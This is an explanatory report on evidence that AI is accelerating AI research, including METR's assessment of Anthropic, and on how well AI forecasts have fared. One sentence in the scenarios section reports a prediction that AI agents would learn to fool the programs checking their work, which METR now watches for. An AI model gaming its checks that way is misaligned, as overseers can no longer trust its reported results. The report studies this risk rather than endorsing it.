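The formula for *r* describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues consider the present mixture of people and AI, and estimate how much more productive AI research becomes when the ECI rises by one point. In their rough calibration, the gain must be at least 15% per point for acceleration to sustain itself, and it has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over a year in which the index rises by 14 points, 15% per point would make research seven times as productive, and 9% would make it 3.3 times as productive. On their figures, the feedback is therefore too weak to sustain acceleration,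 although they see signs that it is getting stronger. The 9% depends on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, which can be too high.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

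According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the project. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Their main yardstick was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

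| Analysis | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The figure across all developers is lower, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own data would be the better guide.

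METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If the 80% guess is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace, from 1 to 1.9. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied the pace by roughly 1.6. The same calculation with the all-developer figure gives 1.3. Both estimates exclude whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.

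Anthropic had answered a slightly different question in August, when it estimated how much faster its research was going than it would without any AI. Its public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The central estimate in the private version was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

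Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted material including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers move faster. As a result, outsiders can't check METR's finding, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

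METR disclosed other weaknesses too. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR added that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. The benchmarks behind the estimate are also increasingly saturated.

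A single average for the year since October 2025 supports the claim of a speed-up, but it can't show whether the speed-up is still growing. METR gives AI more of the credit for the current acceleration than for its beginning in late 2025, which weakly suggests that it is. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. The evidence so far is against the claim that AI could continue alone. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

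### Counting code, and asking the people who write it

Other companies have not given outsiders comparable access, so forecasters mostly depend on figures the companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains the fullest set, and Chan and colleagues add the share of research that AI does with only high-level supervision.

| Measure | Anthropic's figure for 2026 | How it can mislead |
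|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that AI wrote | More than 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025 | AI may write code that people would have written just as soon |
| Code per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter | Long-winded or unimportant code counts in full |
| Share of research that AI leads | 26% in August, up from 1% in March | The easiest work goes to AI first |
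| Staff estimates of their own output | About 4 times as much as without AI, in March | People are poor judges of their own speed |

The share of research is especially sensitive to who does the rating. Anthropic said in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that the estimate uses ratings from its own models.

The eightfold rise in code looks like the most dramatic of these figures, and Anthropic itself says that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what it might mean in one of METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates. His starting point is that researchers spend about half their time coding and the rest on work such as planning and interpreting results. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output is

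output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. But faster researchers still need compute for their experiments, so with Greenblatt's share of 55% for researchers, overall research speeds up by a factor of only 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

The speedup shrinks further if the new code is less useful than the old. In an early METR trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task as developers without it. Suppose AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code and half of what remains has little value, as one of Kwa's colleagues suggested it might. Output of useful code is then 2.7 times as high, researchers are 1.6 times as productive, and research as a whole is only 1.3 times as fast.

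Kwa thinks such large discounts are unlikely, and concludes that coding agents have probably more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic produce. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then more than tripled in half a year. He doubts that newer models are much wordier than those of late 2025, so he doesn't think wordiness explains most of the later rise. His argument assumes that people divide their time sensibly. If engineers generate code because it has become easy or enjoyable, more code would not necessarily mean more progress.

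The staff estimates come from a poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, whose median answer was a fourfold gain. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because of earlier work by METR. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Models were far weaker then, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the developers' misjudgment is a reason to discount later surveys.

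METR had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for a possible large acceleration before AI automates all research.

Controlled trials avoid the problem of self-assessment, but they take months to run, and by the end companies are using newer models. Developers who depend on AI may refuse to take part if they might have to work without it, which leaves a less typical group. Trials can also overcount successes if they judge the finished work by automatic tests. METR found in March 2026 that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

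### How a tenfold speed-up becomes 1.8

If a research project takes ten hours, half of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding drops from five hours to half an hour. The other work still takes five hours, so the project takes 5.5 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take five hours, so faster coding alone could at most double the project's speed.

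Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times as fast | If it goes 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

Across the top row, a far better coding model adds almost nothing. Most of the gain comes further down the table, when AI takes over the last few human tasks. A modest speed-up today could therefore be followed by a very large one, or by none if the remaining tasks prove hard to automate. Anthropic has already met one such bottleneck. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, so the company has added an automated reviewer.

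Amdahl's law is stricter than Kwa's model because it assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, engineers could at most double their output of useful code before the other work held them back. Anthropic reports eight times as much code. Either extra code can partly replace other work, as when a researcher tests ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test, or much of the new code adds little.

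### Can AI choose what to try next?

The most important task that humans still do may be research judgement, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. AI is already very good at running experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

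AI agents have also run a more open-ended project. Anthropic asked them to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

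To test judgement more directly, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher took a detour. It showed its models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

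These were moments when the human choice left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers made strong choices three times out of four, a model with these scores would do better about 31% of the time overall. The method is also flawed for both sets, because the judge could see where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion and found its hidden problems. The rise from 51% to 64% is still useful evidence, because the flaw applied to both models.

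Anthropic's August risk report included a test of how well models could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model scored 62.8%. The drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 shows that such scores don't rise with every new model. Chan and colleagues note that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

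Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not hold AI back much. It says that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. The arithmetic supports part of this. If people kept only 5% of the work and AI did the rest ten times as fast, research would go about seven times as fast. But however good the models became, research could never go more than 20 times as fast unless they also took over that last 5%.

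### A feedback loop, or better scores on checkable work?

The order of events may be evidence of an early feedback loop. AI took over most of Anthropic's coding, the company's models then improved faster, and growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup. Scores on research judgement also rose. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but is probably approaching it.

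The same evidence fits a narrower explanation. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train models on. A shift of compute into reinforcement learning would raise scores on these tasks without making anyone better at research. According to Newsroom America, models still did poorly on the judgement tasks that METR added in November. If this explanation is right, the faster pace may last only as long as there are checkable tasks left to improve on.

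Both could be partly true. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Much AI research is checkable, since an agent can change a training method, run it and measure the result. A feedback loop could therefore run inside AI research while progress in biology, where experiments are slow and costly, hardly changed. Models could also become excellent at one kind of optimisation, use up the gains available from it, and leave other kinds of improvement to people.

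To distinguish a feedback loop from gains confined to tasks that a program can score, researchers could test whether each new generation of models speeds up progress on work that no program can score, while compute and staff grow no faster than before. A company could give randomly chosen research teams its newest model and leave the others with the previous one. Independent experts who didn't know which team had which model could then judge the plans and results, and the company could measure how much compute each team's discoveries saved. A feedback loop should make the newest model's advantage grow with each generation. If the gains are confined to checkable tasks, the teams with the newest model would finish more experiments but not choose better ones, and the compute saved would level off.

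The companies already have some of the necessary data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produced. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but the estimates are redacted.

Benchmark trends alone will take longer to settle the question. Even a pace at Anthropic next year of 2.7 times the old one would fall within METR's interval for the past year, so it would not rule out a fixed speed-up. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements.

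Public contests offer a small check that doesn't require any company's permission. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model in the least time, and METR has sorted the improvements into those found by people and those found by AI agents. If agents found a growing share of the improvements and the record time also fell faster, that would be public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, though only on a task where progress can be measured by timing it.

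## How do forecasters ask and answer the question, and how well have they done?

There is no agreed measure of AI progress, so forecasters ask about things they can check. They predict the best score on one test, the level of an index, the average of several measures or the verdict of a panel. Some write scenarios and estimate how likely each one is. A good question stays close to what people want to know and has a clear answer on its closing date. Many questions about AI have lacked one of these qualities.

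### One test, one date

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. One was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 forecasters. Several of the questions were harder to resolve than they seemed.

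While forecasters were still answering, OpenAI announced o3, which it had not yet released, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24%. Anyone who had answered a week earlier had started from a much lower score. The final score on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, came from testing Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, but nobody had tested them. Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer.

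Saturation limits how far ahead such questions are useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier to FrontierMath in the summer of 2025, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A three-year question about scores on that tier could have measured little further progress after just over a year.

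Questions about more ambitious thresholds stay open longer, but the forecasts depend on how the threshold is defined. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has separate questions on "weak" and "strong" artificial general intelligence (AGI), each with its own criteria. RAND reports that estimates on questions of this kind have fallen from about 50 years away to about five, even where the criteria include robotics. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to put the machines to work, was 2116. Different wordings of the same definition moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

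### An index or a basket

An index such as the ECI takes longer to saturate because Epoch AI can add harder tests to it, but its listed scores can shift by a few points, as GPT-6 Astra's did in autumn 2026. In January 2026, when the record ECI score was 154, Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that her median forecast for the record at the end of the year was 169. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, so her median was too low. If the record had ended within a few points of 169, whether her median was too low could have depended on which version of the index she used.

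A question writer can avoid most of this by taking both scores from the same table. For example, the writer could ask, "On 1 December 2027, does Epoch AI list any model at least 7 points above the best model released by 1 December 2026?" If Epoch AI rescales the index, both scores change together. The writer must also say whether unreleased models count. Counting them lets AI companies influence the result by choosing what to publish, but if they are excluded, a year of rapid progress can look like a plateau because a company kept its best model to itself.

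Forecasters can also combine measures that have no common unit. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario containing dated predictions about benchmarks, revenue, computing power and much else. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, gave each prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

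They put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later revised that to 75%. Individual results varied widely. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

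The average therefore depends on which predictions are included and how they are combined. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the forecasters had intended, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. The speed-up from AI in software research also looked far behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting value.

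### Asking people to judge

Panels can assess things that no test covers, if judges can be found and they agree. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, usually on general questions rather than AI.

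The study measured progress by effective compute, which is how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using the methods available when they built an older one. If the newer model uses twice the compute and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. As a hypothetical example, if it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

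To compare models that differ greatly in ability, METR imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other evidence to judge each model's economic value. Nobody has appointed the panel, and its members might well disagree. Some forecasters also seem to have interpreted the question differently than METR intended.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then gave the probability they would assign if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would reach that level, rather than how reaching it would affect the pace of research. Assuming high scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks changed the forecasts little, because many forecasters already expected such scores by 2027. The exact percentages mean little,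 since there were only 18 forecasters and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude, but the study did identify an observation that would bring the two groups closer together.

Letting a single judge decide how a question resolves prevents disagreement about the answer, but makes the answer one person's opinion. For example, a 2022 tournament included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

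The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows how easily readers can mistake a forecast about a vote for a forecast about the world. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who make checkable predictions every month. In one of the first results to draw attention, *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance of a slow one.

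A reader objected that the experts had answered a different question. In the corrected wording, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality in 2030. One expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose it, while another could see a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first thinks the rapid scenario has no chance of winning the vote.

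Numerical scores have not settled whether AI can match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, predicted this would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. Dominus (2026) adds in *The Copier Line* that on questions taken from prediction markets, no entrant had convincingly beaten the market price it was given. Cowen looks close to right if the 2024 scores are a fair baseline, but the institute would need new human forecasts to confirm it.

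### Scenarios, with and without probabilities

Some forecasters write scenarios, which describe possible futures instead of estimating a single number. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. In the four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The team considers all four plausible and assigns no probabilities, and the experts it consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off.

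Such sets of scenarios help governments prepare for several futures, and they give descriptions to compare progress against, but no outcome can show that the OECD was wrong. In the OECD's slower scenario, AI in 2030 can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. In the scenario where progress continues, it can do many digital jobs that take a month. METR's November 2026 results put the time horizon at about a working week, so on software tasks the best models have already reached roughly what the slower scenario describes for 2030. At the current pace, they would reach a one-month horizon about seven months later. The comparison is rough because the OECD's projections use an 80% success rate, and its scenarios also cover robots, creativity and social skills, where AI may be much further behind.

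People can check a dated scenario against what happened. In the "Plateau" scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, models in 2026 still make mistakes in basic reasoning, a shortage of data limits progress and American investment stalls. In fact, American investment kept growing fast and models kept improving. The scenario's prediction that AI agents would learn to fool the programs that check their work was better, and METR's staff now look for this behavior when they score models.

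Readers often read a detailed scenario as a prediction of its date. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, every other year less, and all the years after 2028 together more than half. A scenario set in 2027 would then show the most likely year, even though the forecaster thinks AGI will probably arrive after 2028.

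### A worked forecast

One such question is whether the best ECI score will rise by at least 7 points in the next twelve months, from 174 to 181 or more. A simple way to answer is to give each possible pace a weight, multiply it by the chance of reaching 181 at that pace, and add up the results. The weights below and the faster pace of 21 points a year are illustrative. The other two paces are the present trend and the older trend for models without reasoning.

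| Case | Expected rise | Weight | Chance of at least 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 21 points | 25% | almost 100% |
| Same pace | 14 points | 45% | 99% |
| Slower | 6 points | 25% | 37% |
| No rise | 0 points | 5% | 1% |

The last column allows for scatter. The uncertainty in a single score is about 2 points, and a rise is the difference between two scores, so the typical error is √(2² + 2²), or roughly 3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of success in each case is

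Φ((expected rise − 7)/3)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The overall forecast is then

0.25 × 1.00 + 0.45 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.79

or 79%. Without scatter it would be 70%, because the slower case would always fall just short. The exact threshold matters for the same reason. Lowering it from 7 points to 5 raises the forecast to 86%.

The answer changes with different weights or a longer horizon. The table lists the weights in this order: faster, same pace, slower, no rise. Over three years, an average of 7 points a year adds up to 21 points.

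| Weights | At least 7 points in one year | At least 7 points in three years | At least 21 points in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 45%, 25%, 5% | 79% | 95% | 74% |
| 10%, 30%, 40%, 20% | 55% | 80% | 46% |
| 40%, 45%, 13%, 2% | 89% | 98% | 87% |

Over three years, the 7-point question becomes easy because even the slower case yields 18 points, so the answer would be no only if progress almost completely stopped. The 21-point question is a better test of whether progress will hold up, and its probability varies by 41 percentage points across the three sets of weights.

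The same weights may not suit both horizons, because three years leave more time for funding to run out or for AI to speed up its own development. Moving 20 points of weight in the first row from "same pace" to the two extremes, 10 to each, lowers the three-year forecasts to 85% and 64%.

The starting point matters even more. Fable 5.2's record score was about 6 points above Epoch AI's trend line, and a record is more likely than an ordinary score to be partly due to luck. If the trend line, at 168, is a better guide to the frontier's true level, a year of progress at the usual pace ends at 182, only 8 points above the record. With the first set of weights and the same scatter, the chance of a 7-point rise over the record is then 54% instead of 79%. A forecaster who is unsure about the starting point should choose a probability between those two.

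A base rate can help forecasters choose the weights. Gott's rule, for instance, gives a pace that has held for two years a 67% chance of lasting another year, compared with 45% in the example. Forecasters can't use the calculation to tell which figure is right, but they can use it to find out whether they disagree about the weights, the scatter or the starting point.

### How the surveys and tournaments turned out

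The AI Digest survey closed at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compares the median forecasts with the results, here with the benchmark scores that followed the o3 announcement:

| Measure | When people answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (people score about 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
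| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, which is a good record for a year in which several scores more than doubled. But the forecasters were not typical. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it sooner, so an accurate one-year forecast is weak evidence of who is right about the longer run.

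The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median chances of a higher rating were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where a "yes" counts as 1:

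(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²)/3 ≈ 0.26

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The median forecasts therefore did no better than that, although three questions are far too few to prove much.

Forecasts made further ahead were much less accurate. The 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and by 2025 organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. Four concerned AI benchmarks or contests, and the table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

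| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI every time, and the superforecasters did so by more. The same people were too optimistic about some other technologies, so general caution about technology doesn't explain the error. They expected machines to be removing at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 as they were, and expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

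Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median did not beat that rule either. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risks, so a strong short-term record is weak evidence about what someone predicts for 2100.

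One of the long-range developments that LEAP asked about has already happened. In the late summer of 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. They gave it 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Aigazine. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. If the 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2030, the experts gave about a 5% chance to a solution this early. One surprise doesn't show that the panel is badly calibrated, but this result, like the Olympiad result, came sooner than forecasters expected.

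LEAP has since added questions more directly about the pace of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panellists considered how AI might speed up AI research. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeats an early question about AI's impact by 2040 and adds one on METR's time horizon. Repeating a question shows how much the experts change their minds long before the outcome is known.

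### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third out of 421 in the survey on 2025. She overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and she forecast revenue of $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

By March, Cotra thought that her January forecast for the longest time horizon of 2026, a median of 24 hours with a likely range of 15 to 40, was much too low. She noted that METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, though only four reliably. It seemed implausible to her that, after ten more months of progress, models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if a horizon that long could be measured.

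Cotra also had a reason to expect faster growth. A project that takes months is often a collection of smaller jobs, unlike an hour of debugging. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them, with some managing the others, might make progress on projects of almost any size. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because people on a project also rely on an unwritten understanding of the whole.

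METR's November results were about 40 hours, or one working week. That was close to the upper end of her January range, so her January median was too low. Her March guess was probably too high, because getting from 40 hours to 100 takes nearly five months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The March comparison is less certain because METR's enlarged suite has more open-ended tasks than the one she had in mind.

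Some of her other predictions show how much the wording matters. She listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four. One was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The mathematics is clearly good enough, but someone could still argue that "from scratch" includes choosing the problem and writing the whole paper without help.

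She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. She defined this as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than a quarter. No company will run that experiment, so judges would have to estimate the result. METR found that AI still needs human help with the most important parts of model training, which suggests that AI research won't be that automated by the end of the year.

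### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published unusually detailed accounts of how its forecasts have changed. In the scenario, AI automates all coding at the start of 2027. A roughly equivalent milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone had moved to late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

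In April Kokotajlo (2026) gave earlier dates, mid-2028 for himself and mid-2030 for Lifland. They had switched to METR's newer task suite, added new models, and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought full coding automation would require from three years to one. He made that judgement because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and METR's data could not have shown which figure was right.

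In August the AI Futures Project tried three routes to a date. It extrapolated the time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. The last route is simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were twice as fast with AI, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a factor of 20. The number of doublings needed is

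log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

which takes 21 months and gives a date in the spring of 2028. With his lower bound for the current speed-up, a factor of 1.04, the same formula gives the spring of 2030.

All three routes led to similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement was weak support, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

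The forecasts moved again less than three months later, in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put only a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In even the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

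When something that improbable seems to happen, either the model was wrong or the new measurement is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked mainly for faults in the model. But METR would not have been surprised if the total acceleration at Anthropic, including the part not due to AI, were only 1.3. If it is, there is much less reason for the revision.

Good forecasters change their forecasts in response to evidence, and the group has moved its dates both earlier and later. But its central dates shifted by years within months, which suggests that any one of them needs a wide margin of error. The forecasts since August are also conditional on developers going as fast as the technology allows, so a late arrival won't prove them wrong if a government or company deliberately slows development.

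Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that many other people reconsidered their forecast dates after METR's report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also describes many sceptics. The people who changed their minds were reacting to the same report, so their agreement is not much stronger evidence than the report itself.

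### Do the misses lean one way?

The benchmark forecasts that missed badly were mostly too low. The experts and superforecasters of 2022 underestimated all four AI results, and Cotra's January medians for the time horizon and the ECI were too low. The main exceptions came from people who already expected fast progress. Cotra was too optimistic about most benchmarks in 2025, and *AI 2027* was too optimistic about its basket as a whole.

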